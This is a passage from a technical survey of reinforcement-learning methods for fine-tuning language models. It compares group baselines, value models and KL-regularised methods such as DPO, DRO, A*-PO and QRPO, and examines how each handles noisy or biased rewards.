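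| Method | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 | 0 − 3/7 = −0.43 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| GRPO | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| ReMax, if the extra answer is wrong | 1 | 0 |
| ReMax, if the extra answer is right | 0 | −1 |

ReMax gives a crude baseline for right-or-wrong rewards because it can only subtract 0 or 1. In the first section's example, the policy gives a wrong answer A with probability 0.7 and a right answer B with probability 0.3. The most likely answer is A, so ReMax subtracts 0 and leaves the variance at 0.103, whereas subtracting the expected reward would lower it to 0.034. If A is the right answer instead, ReMax subtracts 1 and the variance is again 0.103, more than five times the variance with no baseline. ReMax is better suited to reward-model scores, since subtracting the extra answer's score removes any offset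 shared by all answers to the prompt.

### Gains and costs

Methods with sampled baselines keep one fewer large model in memory than PPO does, and they avoid the problems of value regression described earlier.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared several baselines on summarisation and dialogue, with models of about 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer.

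| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Value model used only as a baseline (λ = 1, no clipping) | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| Moving average of past rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO with four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The PPO row probably overstates the gap. On the Llama dialogue task, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that something went wrong in the PPO run. In the two middle rows, which are more informative, a moving average did slightly better than a trained value model used as a baseline, and it needs neither a second network nor extra answers.

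Sampled baselines require extra answers. If one reward has variance σ², an RLOO advantage with k answers per prompt has variance σ² · k/(k − 1), compared with σ² for a perfect baseline. Two answers per prompt double the variance, four add a third, and eight add a seventh. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, measured similarly diminishing gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 34.2% with two answers per prompt, 36.3% with four, 37.9% with eight and 38.5% with sixteen. All runs used the same number of training steps, so the larger groups also gave the policy more answers to learn from.

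Some of those answers are wasted, because a group with equal rewards contributes no gradient. With eight accurately marked answers per prompt, this happens 43% of the time when the success rate is 10% or 90%.

The other drawback is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so separating good steps from bad ones requires averaging over many answers. Shan and colleagues tried using the average reward of eight answers as the predicted value for every token, and it approximated the true values poorly. VinePPO assigns credit more finely without a value model by sampling rollouts from intermediate steps, but this requires generating far more text.

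### One false positive in a group

Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are wrong and the checker passes one of them by mistake. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so GRPO gives the false positive an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If the checker had been right, all eight rewards would have been 0 and the group would not have changed the policy.

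| Baseline | False positive | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| RLOO | +1 | −0.14 |
| ReMax, if the extra answer fails | +1 | 0 |
| Value model that predicts 0.01, with λ = 1 | +0.99 | −0.01 |

If all eight answers to a hard prompt are wrong and the checker passes one by mistake, every method reinforces that answer, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation roughly triples its advantage, to 2.65. In an evenly split group, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of 1, so the mistake counts 2.65 times as much as a real success on a prompt of medium difficulty. Without the division, it would count 1.75 times as much. If all eight answers to an easy prompt are right and the checker fails one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65.

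Larger groups don't solve this. If only one of n answers passes, its advantage is √(n − 1), which is 7.9 in a group of 64. Its weight in the group's average falls from 0.33 with eight answers to 0.12 with 64, but the checker also has more chances to err in a larger group. Dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose rewards are all equal, doesn't remove the errors either, because it keeps a group of wrong answers only when the checker has wrongly passed some of them.

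Ahmadian and colleagues tested RLOO by adding zero-mean normal noise, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5, to the reward model's scores. At the two higher levels, RLOO's reward fell much less than that of RAFT, a method that trains only on the highest-scoring answer in each group. A large error can determine which answer RAFT trains on, whereas RLOO spreads the error's effect over the whole group. The test did not include PPO, so it doesn't show whether a sampled baseline is more robust to noise than a value model.

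### Dividing by the standard deviation

The division also changes what training optimises, even when every reward is correct. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. Without the division, the prompt's expected gradient is proportional to ∇p, so training maximises the average success rate. In a large group of right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it gives

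∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, where p is the success rate on a prompt. On any single prompt, the gradient of this objective points in the same direction as the gradient of p, but GRPO gives about five times as much weight to a prompt with a 1% or 99% success rate as to one with a 50% success rate.

These weights can reverse an update. Suppose a policy change would raise the success rate on one prompt from 50% to 52% and lower it on another from 2% to 1%. The average success rate would rise, but the weighted gain on the first prompt is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 and the weighted loss on the second is roughly 7.1 × 0.01 = 0.07, so GRPO pushes against the change. A developer might want to favour hard prompts, but the division favours them even if the developer didn't intend it.

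False positives make the extra weight more dangerous. If the checker passes 2% of wrong answers, a prompt that the policy can never solve has a weight of about 7, and everything the policy learns from that prompt comes from the checker's errors.

With scores from a reward model, the weights can vary even more. Eight answers that score between 5.00 and 5.03 may be equally good, yet dividing by the standard deviation gives them the same spread of advantages as eight answers that score between 2 and 8. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that standard deviations can differ between groups by orders of magnitude when rewards are continuous, and they focus on Dr. GRPO in their experiments with such rewards. Noise-corrected GRPO, described earlier, keeps a divisor but is designed to remove the checker's errors from it.

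### Adding noise to equal rewards

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) deliberately add a small random number to each reward before computing advantages. They draw it either uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 or from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.029. This noise hardly matters in a group with both right and wrong answers, because their rewards differ by 1.

When the rewards in a group are equal apart from noise, GRPO divides that noise by its own standard deviation. Eight wrong answers that would have contributed nothing without the noise then get random advantages with a standard deviation of 1, as large as those in an evenly split group. Making the noise ten times smaller would give the same result, unless the software adds a constant to the divisor. Each answer's random advantage averages zero, so the expected gradient from these groups is still zero, but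 the policy takes a random step.

Such steps could help the policy find better answers, and ReDit improved the reported scores. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 48.0% with GRPO to 52.6% with ReDit on MATH, and from 89.1% to 90.8% on GSM8K. On both benchmarks, 1,000 steps with ReDit matched about 9,000 without it. Noise of ±0.5 made the results worse, and adding noise to continuous scores from a reward model made no difference.

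The paper's theoretical explanation is weak. It relies on the result by Razin and colleagues that training is slow when reward variance is low, and argues that noise speeds up training by adding variance. But that result concerns differences between the rewards of different answers. Noise that changes each time an answer is scored adds variance to the gradient estimate but no information about which answer is better.

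Dr. GRPO doesn't enlarge the noise, yet adding noise improved its accuracy on GSM8K by 1.6 points, almost as much as GRPO's 1.7. Random steps may still explain the improvement, because optimisers such as Adam can also enlarge small gradients. The improvement may also come from the clipping effect discussed with coin-toss rewards.

### The case for bringing value models back

Group baselines may work least well for very long answers. In *JustRL II* (2026), the MiniCPM RL Team trained MiniCPM5-2B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with answers of up to 128,000 tokens. They first used dynamic sampling and a group baseline with eight answers per prompt and no standardisation. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 61% to 74% in the first 150 steps and did not improve in the next 250.

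Meanwhile, the average answer to the test problems grew from about 30,000 tokens to between 45,000 and 50,000. The share of answers that reached the length limit rose from 1% to between 6% and 8%, and more answers were repetitive. Throughout the run, every answer received the same reward in 55% to 70% of the sampled groups, so training discarded more than half of the policy's answers.

The team blames problems with wrong labels or unsuitable difficulty, and a baseline that can't show which parts of a long answer helped. According to the page for the starting model, OpenBMB's *JustRL II base model*, they checked about 100,000 problems for solvability, compared the labels with solutions from strong models, and removed problems that the policy already solved eight times out of eight, which left 32,412. They kept the groups but added a value model that started from the policy's weights. It supplied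 token-level advantages with a λ that depends on answer length, as in VAPO. With these changes, accuracy reached 81% by step 334.

It is unclear how much of the 7-point gain came from the value model. The report says the two runs in its main comparison used the same data, but it also describes the group-baseline run as training on the original problems. If the latter is true, cleaner labels in the other run could explain part of the difference. The new recipe also discourages excessively long answers, which would directly help with one of the symptoms.

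In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) bring back the value model for a different reason, to train with only one answer per prompt. Their sequence-level PPO trains this model to predict, from the prompt alone, the probability that the policy will answer correctly. The advantage is the reward minus this prediction. Every token gets the same advantage, so the method doesn't give finer credit than GRPO. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models.

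| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| PPO with λ = 1 | 44.1% | 56.4% |
| RLOO | 46.2% | 57.0% |
| ReMax | 46.7% | 57.1% |
| GRPO with eight answers per prompt | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| SPPO | 48.1% | 58.1% |
| SPPO with a 1.5B value model | not tested | 58.6% |

SPPO beat GRPO by only 1.0 and 0.7 points. The larger claim is that SPPO matched GRPO's best result 5.9 times faster.

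SPPO trains its value model with cross-entropy, so Wang and colleagues also tried that loss in ordinary token-level PPO. Accuracy still declined, and they stopped the run after 500 steps. They attribute the decline to the value model, which could tell right answers from wrong ones only near the end of the answer. At λ = 1, however, errors in the value model add noise to the gradient without biasing it, so this can't be the whole explanation.

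Predicting success from the prompt alone is not easy either. On 200 held-out prompts, the predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the policy's measured success rates. They were about 0.8 for prompts that the policy almost always solved and about 0.5 for those it almost never solved. A wrong answer to such a prompt therefore gets an advantage of about −0.5, whereas it would get 0 in a group of eight wrong answers that were all marked correctly. These extra contributions to the gradient average out to zero, but they make it noisier.

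### Cheaper updates without a value model

Supporters of sampled baselines can reply that their methods could still be made to use less compute. PS-PPO, by Hwang and Kim, reduces the compute needed to train on long answers by picking a random cut-off for each answer and computing gradients only for the tokens before it. If token t has probability ξ_t of being included, the method multiplies its gradient by 1/ξ_t when it is included, so the expected update is the same as for the full answer. For example, a token included a quarter of the time counts four times as much when it is included.

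This reweighting adds variance. Hwang and Kim limit it by cutting less often where the outcome still seems uncertain. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 continuations from various points in its answers and found that the success rate often settled well before the end, so the later tokens had little effect on the outcome.

With answers of up to 1,024 tokens, PS-PPO computed gradients for 128 tokens per answer on average. It cut the time for each update by 33% to 45% and peak memory by 15% to 17%. Its accuracy was close to that of DAPO, the strongest full-length method. At 4,096 tokens, its updates were 3.3 times faster than DAPO's.

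These times exclude the time spent generating answers. In one of the experiments by Wei, Pu and colleagues, where models work in a computer terminal, generation took about 80% of GRPO's computing time. If the same split applied here, a 45% saving on the rest would shorten training by only about 9%. PS-PPO also does not solve the credit problem. On average, it reproduces an update that gives tokens written after the outcome is settled as much credit as the tokens that decided it.

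### PPO and GRPO at the same batch size

Most comparisons of the two approaches use a single batch size, and that choice can determine which one performs better. Wei, Pu and colleagues therefore gave PPO and GRPO the same number of answers per update and the same policy objective, and varied the batch size across more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models.

They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one, so it is 1 if the method has no error of direction. The noise scale ν is the variance of the gradient from a single answer divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B answers, the expected cosine is approximately

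c / √(1 + ν/B).

A larger batch reduces the effect of ν but can't raise the cosine above c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 answers per batch, PPO's expected cosine is 0.64 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000, they are 0.90 and 0.95. The two are equal at about 3,700 answers.

In training, PPO's lead over GRPO disappeared as batches grew. When Qwen2.5-3B learned mathematics, the best PPO variant beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 answers, but GRPO tied or led with 1,024 and 4,096. When Qwen3.5-4B learned terminal tasks, which run to tens of thousands of tokens, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 and 512 answers, and the methods tied at 2,048. In these tasks, PPO with 128 answers matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. At 2,048, GRPO took 18% to 29% less computing time than PPO.

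On Pendulum, a simulated control task, GRPO needed larger batches to overtake the PPO variant that relied most on its value model when episodes were longer. The crossover came at a batch size of 4 for episodes of 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions, and 65,536 for 200. PPO variants that relied less on the value model's later predictions performed better with large batches. In the control tasks, using the value model only as a baseline worked almost exactly as well as the lightest bootstrapping, so PPO's advantage there did not require token-level bootstrapping.

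PPO's value models in these experiments were pretrained and received information hidden from the policy: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests in the terminal tasks. An ordinary value model without these advantages might do worse, particularly since *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* found that value predictions were flat within an answer. The terminal results also come from only one training run per setting.

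The main experiments don't vary the error rate of the rewards, but we can use the formula to estimate its effect. Random flips multiply GRPO's average gradient by J and leave its variance roughly unchanged, so the noise scale grows by about 1/J². At J = 0.7 it doubles, and GRPO would need about twice as many answers per batch to estimate the gradient's direction as accurately as before. That should favour PPO, unless the flips damage its value model even more. A checker that keeps passing the same wrong answer lowers the alignment of both methods, and a value model with access to a faulty answer key may learn to predict the undeserved reward sooner.

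## Fitting the optimal policy without a learned value function

PPO and GRPO improve the current policy a little at a time. Another family of methods starts from a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and trains the model to match that policy. The formula contains one unknown number for each prompt, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle it.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

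For a prompt x, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If we solve the first equation for r and substitute the result into the training objective, we get

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The last KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the best policy, and β log Z(x) is the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach on the prompt x. β log Z(x) is therefore the value function of the best policy, not the current one, and it is a single number for each prompt.

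In the earlier prompt, the reference policy gives a wrong answer A with probability 0.7 and a right answer B with probability 0.3. The rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. At β = 0.5, Z is 0.7 + 0.3e² = 2.92. The best policy gives B with probability 0.76, and the value of the prompt is 0.5 log 2.92 = 0.54.

Taking logarithms of the formula gives

r(x, y) − β log Z(x) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

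so a developer can train the policy by regression, minimising

(r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)))²,

where V(x) stands for β log Z(x). The equation holds for every answer, so the answers can come from an old dataset as well as from the current policy. The difficulty is V(x), because nobody can sum over every possible answer.

| Method | Training data | How it handles β log Z(x) |
|---|---|---|
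| DRO | Single answers with scores | Trains a value model to predict it |
| DPO | Preferences between two answers | Cancels it |
| REBEL | Two answers with scores | Cancels it |
| Reward partitioning | Several scored answers per prompt | Estimates it from those answers |
| A*-PO | New answers from the current policy | Estimates it beforehand from the reference policy's answers |
| QRPO | Single answers with scores | Changes the reward so that the value is known |

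### DRO learns the value by regression

*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which trains the policy and a value model together on the squared error above. The paper proves that the best policy and its value are the only solution with zero error, provided that the data cover every answer the reference policy could give.

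The value model matters more here than in PPO, where it serves as a baseline. An error in V(x) cancels on average when the policy generates its own training answers, but not when the answers come from a fixed dataset. If V(x) is 0.1 too high and β is 0.1, the target probability of every answer to x in the dataset is too low by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The policy can meet those targets by moving probability to unscored answers outside the dataset.

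Richemond and colleagues trained T5 language models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored answers, and had Google's PaLM 2 compare the results. They also trained KTO, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks and treats Z as the same for every prompt in a batch.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
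| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

Part of DRO's lead may come from better data. DRO was trained on each answer's score, while KTO was trained only on whether that score was above its batch's average.

The value regression caused little trouble in these runs. The win rate against the starting model stayed between 76.8% and 79.1% when the value model's learning rate was changed by a factor of 50. In shorter runs, using one value for a whole batch lowered the win rate from 76.6% to 72.1%, and making the policy and value model share a network lowered it to 55.5%. Predicting one number per prompt is much easier than predicting one at every token of a long answer, so these results are weak evidence about PPO's value models.

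### DPO and REBEL cancel the value

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x). Subtracting one answer's equation from the other's therefore removes it:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β [log(π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log(π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))].

REBEL uses squared error to fit the right-hand side to the difference between two scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes the right-hand side for the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy to preference labels, so it needs no separate reward model. Neither method is affected if a reward model adds the same offset to the score of every answer to a prompt.

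Cancelling the value also discards information. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a pairwise loss may lower the probability of one of the two answers even when both are better than what the model currently writes. The loss constrains only the gap between the two, so training often lowers both probabilities, and the lost probability can move to answers outside the data.

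### Mislabelled preferences

DPO learns the preferences in the labels, including the mistakes. Suppose annotators reverse a share ε of their choices at random. A true preference probability p then appears in the data as ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With ε = 0.2, a reward gap of 2 produces a preference rate of 0.73 instead of 0.88, and DPO fits a gap of about 1. The fitted gap cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however large the true gap is. Random reversals therefore keep the order of answers but shrink the gaps between them.

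This assumes there is enough data to average out the label noise. But most pairs have only one label, and when that label is reversed, a flexible policy can lower the DPO loss on the pair by raising the worse response's implicit reward relative to the better one's.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes a loss, known as rDPO, that removes the average effect of random reversals. If L(y_c, y_r) is the DPO loss with y_c as the chosen answer and y_r as the rejected one, the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is

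[(1 − ε) L(y_c, y_r) − ε L(y_r, y_c)] / (1 − 2ε).

This is the backward correction from an earlier section, applied to pairs. Its divisor is Youden's index with both error rates equal to ε.

Once the policy strongly favours one answer, a label that agrees has almost no pull on it under ordinary DPO, while a label that disagrees has a pull of nearly 1. With an assumed reversal rate of ε = 0.2, the corrected loss changes these pulls to 0.33 and 1.33. Four agreeing labels then balance one disagreeing label, so reversals at that rate no longer limit the gap. However, the correction needs the value of ε.

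*Provably Robust DPO* reports that rDPO handled noisy labels better than ordinary DPO and other heuristics on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues. Another variant, Dr. DPO, gives pairs different weights during training instead of using a known error rate. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced Dr. DPO, notes that the parameter controlling those weights may need tuning for each task.

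*CompassDPO* (2026) later compared these methods after reversing 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Every method got worse as the rate rose. rDPO declined more slowly than ordinary DPO but still got noticeably worse at the higher rates, and Dr. DPO was the best of the existing methods. The paper's own method did better still, but that result needs independent confirmation.

The reversals in that test were random. As with the corrections for flipped marks, a single error rate cannot describe a systematic bias such as a preference for longer answers.

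### Reward partitioning estimates the value from the dataset

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, keep DRO's regression but replace its value model with a calculation. For each prompt, they add up the dataset's answers:

Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j | x) exp(r_j/β).

Ẑ equals Z(x) only if the dataset contains every answer the reference policy could give. A few long answers account for almost none of that policy's probability, so Ẑ is far too small. If we substitute Ẑ into the regression, the target probabilities of the dataset's answers sum to one. Taken literally, the formula trains the policy to give only those answers, in proportions that depend partly on reward. With one answer per prompt, the reward cancels and the method becomes plain imitation.

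Faye and colleagues trained six models of 77 million to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. On held-out prompts from that dataset, GPT-4o preferred their method to DRO in 84.5% to 89.8% of comparisons, and to supervised fine-tuning, which imitates answers, in 81.4% to 89.4%. DRO therefore seems to have been hardly better than supervised fine-tuning in these runs, although Richemond and colleagues had found a clear gain over their supervised starting model. The lead over DRO was much smaller on four benchmarks from outside the training data, where GPT-4o preferred Faye and colleagues' method in 49.7% to 59.5% of comparisons.

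In one ablation, Faye and colleagues kept only a quarter of the answers to each prompt. UltraFeedback normally has four answers per prompt, so this left one, and with only one answer the formula should ignore the reward. Yet GPT-4o still chose the method's answers over those from supervised fine-tuning in 77.9% to 85.8% of comparisons. If the experiments followed the formula, most of the advantage over supervised fine-tuning did not depend on rewards.

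They also tested noise by adding normally distributed errors to rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The table shows GPT-4o's win rates against supervised fine-tuning for three of the models.

| Standard deviation of the noise | FlanT5-XL | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.2% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| 0.1 | 89.5% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.0% | 87.3% |
| 1.0 | 82.1% | 83.4% | 83.7% |

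All six models scored higher with a little noise than with none, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Noise as large as the spread of the rewards lowered scores by only 4 to 5 points. The test was mild, though, because β was 1. At β = 0.1, the same errors would change the target log-probabilities ten times as much. The test did not include DRO, so it doesn't show whether removing the value model helps with noise.

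### A*-PO estimates the value before training

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate the value in a sounder way. Their method, A*-PO, samples eight answers to each prompt from the reference policy and computes

V̂(x) = β log[(1/8) Σ_i exp(r_i/β)].

Because the answers come from the reference policy, the average inside the logarithm is an unbiased estimate of Z(x). The logarithm makes V̂ slightly too low on average, but the error shrinks with more samples if the reference policy sometimes succeeds. The second stage samples one new answer per prompt from the current policy and runs the regression on those answers.

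In practice, the two stages use different values of β, 0.5 for estimating the value and 0.001 for training. If the reference policy solves a prompt 30% of the time, the optimal value is 0.54 at β = 0.5 but about 0.999 at β = 0.001. The training targets are therefore far from those of the optimal policy. The method still works because the answers come from the current policy, so V̂ acts as a baseline. A*-PO in this form is close to a policy gradient with a fixed, precomputed baseline.

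On mathematics, A*-PO matched the alternatives with less training time. After training on MATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.2% on MATH-500 with A*-PO, 74.6% with REBEL, 74.4% with PPO and 73.2% with GRPO. A*-PO took 11.0 hours, about half as long as PPO or GRPO. With two smaller models, the four methods scored within about a point of one another. GRPO used only two answers per prompt, which makes its baseline noisy.

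False positives inflate the value estimates. If a checker passes 10% of wrong answers, a prompt the policy can never solve has an expected pass rate of 0.1, which gives a value of about 0.25 instead of 0. Brantley and colleagues also found that dropping prompts whose eight answers all failed made training 28% faster without reducing accuracy. With the checker above, 57% of unsolvable prompts would remain after this filtering.

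### Why noise inflates an estimated value

Exponentials turn zero-mean noise into bias. Suppose each score has an independent normal error e with mean zero and standard deviation s. Then

E[exp(e/β)] = exp(s²/(2β²)),

and an estimate of β log Z(x) from many such scores is too high by s²/(2β). With s = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the excess is 1.25, more than the whole difference between a right and a wrong answer. More samples only make the estimate settle on the inflated value. With just eight samples the excess would be roughly 0.5, because eight draws rarely include the extreme errors that dominate the average.

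DRO's regression avoids this bias because its value model fits an average of the scores themselves, so zero-mean errors that change from one scoring to the next cancel out. This makes a learned value more robust to such errors than one computed from exponentiated rewards.

When the errors are fixed, as in a trained reward model, the inflated value is correct for the faulty scores. The best policy under those scores favours overrated answers so strongly that the average error of its answers is s²/β, or 2.5 in this example. The KL penalty offsets 1.25 of that, and the other 1.25 remains as apparent value. Even a perfect estimate of Z(x) does not prevent this over-optimisation.

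Estimating Z(x) by sampling can fail even without noise. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if the rewards are standard normal and β is 0.1, a usable estimate needs around 10⁴⁰ answers per prompt, because extremely rare high rewards dominate the sum.

### QRPO makes the value known

Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's answers to that prompt that score no higher. For continuous scores, the quantiles of the reference policy's own answers are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The partition function is then the same for every prompt:

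Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77. Training therefore raises the probability of answers above the 77th percentile and lowers it for the rest. An answer at the 90th percentile should become 3.7 times as likely as under the reference policy, and a median answer should become about a fifteenth as likely.

QRPO still has to estimate each answer's quantile from sampled answers. With n samples, the standard error for an answer at quantile q is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is 0.16 for a median answer and ten samples. This error is large when β is 0.1, but far smaller than the error in estimating Z(x) from raw scores that are normally distributed.

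Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a DPO variant that adjusts for answer length. They trained 225 models with each method and took the labels and scores from the same reward model, ArmoRM. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model.

| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
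| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO scored highest with Llama and roughly tied for first with Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO reached 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 20.9% before training. Matrenok and colleagues left out DRO, which had no public implementation, and did not test PPO or GRPO.

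These results are only weak evidence that the exact partition function matters. Training for the chat models used one reference answer per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference answer, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the training answer scores at least as high as the reference. The best chat results also used β as low as 0.0003, where β log Z is about 0.998 and the targets are too extreme for any policy to reach.

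Matrenok and colleagues also found less length bias in QRPO and REBEL than in DPO and SimPO. They suggest that the length correction ArmoRM's developers made to its scores is lost when the scores are converted to preference labels. But the Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback had a raw win rate of 65.6% and a length-controlled win rate of 49.8%, which suggests that its answers had become longer.

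### What quantiles do to reward errors

Quantiles remove any miscalibration that preserves the order of the answers. In the earlier example, a reward model scored three equally likely answers 0, 1 and 10 when the correct scores were 0, 1 and 2. The answers' quantiles are 1/3, 2/3 and 1 under both sets of scores.

They also limit the damage from extreme scores. With continuous scores, the optimal policy makes any answer at most about 1/β times as likely as the reference policy does. At β = 0.1, an overrated answer that the reference policy produces once in a million samples would appear at most about once in 100,000.

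Independent noise no longer inflates the value of the prompt, but it lowers the average observed quantile of good answers towards the middle. Suppose true rewards and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. An answer whose true reward is at the 90th percentile then has an average observed quantile of 0.77. That equals the threshold at β = 0.1, so on average training doesn't make this very good answer more likely.

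Quantiles also discard the size of the differences between answers. If all the answers to a prompt are equally good, their scores differ only because of scoring error, yet the quantiles still spread from 0 to 1.

When rewards only mark answers right or wrong, their quantiles are not uniform, so the exact formula for Z fails. The quantiles can also be very close together. If the reference policy solves a prompt 1% of the time, a wrong answer has a quantile of 0.99 and a right one has 1, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy would raise the odds of a right answer by only 11%. Matrenok and colleagues derive a version for rewards with few possible values but did not focus on this case.

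### When the wrong answer scores higher

None of these methods can correct a training signal that ranks a wrong answer above a right one. The length-biased reward model from the earlier example gives the wrong answer A a score of 1.2 and the right answer B a score of 1. The reference policy again gives A with probability 0.7, and β is 0.1. The table shows how the optimal policy for each training signal changes the odds of A against B.

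| Training signal | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|
| Correct rewards of 0 and 1 | Fall by a factor of 22,000 |
| Biased scores, as in DRO or REBEL | Rise by a factor of 7.4 |
| Quantiles of the biased scores, as in QRPO | Rise by a factor of 1,100 |
| Preference labels that always follow the biased scores, as in DPO | Rise without limit |

The quantiles magnify a small error, turning a lead of 0.2 points into a lead of 0.7 in quantile. Preference labels discard the size of the lead. A more accurate value for the prompt would not change any row, because β log Z(x) is the same for both answers and cancels out of their odds.
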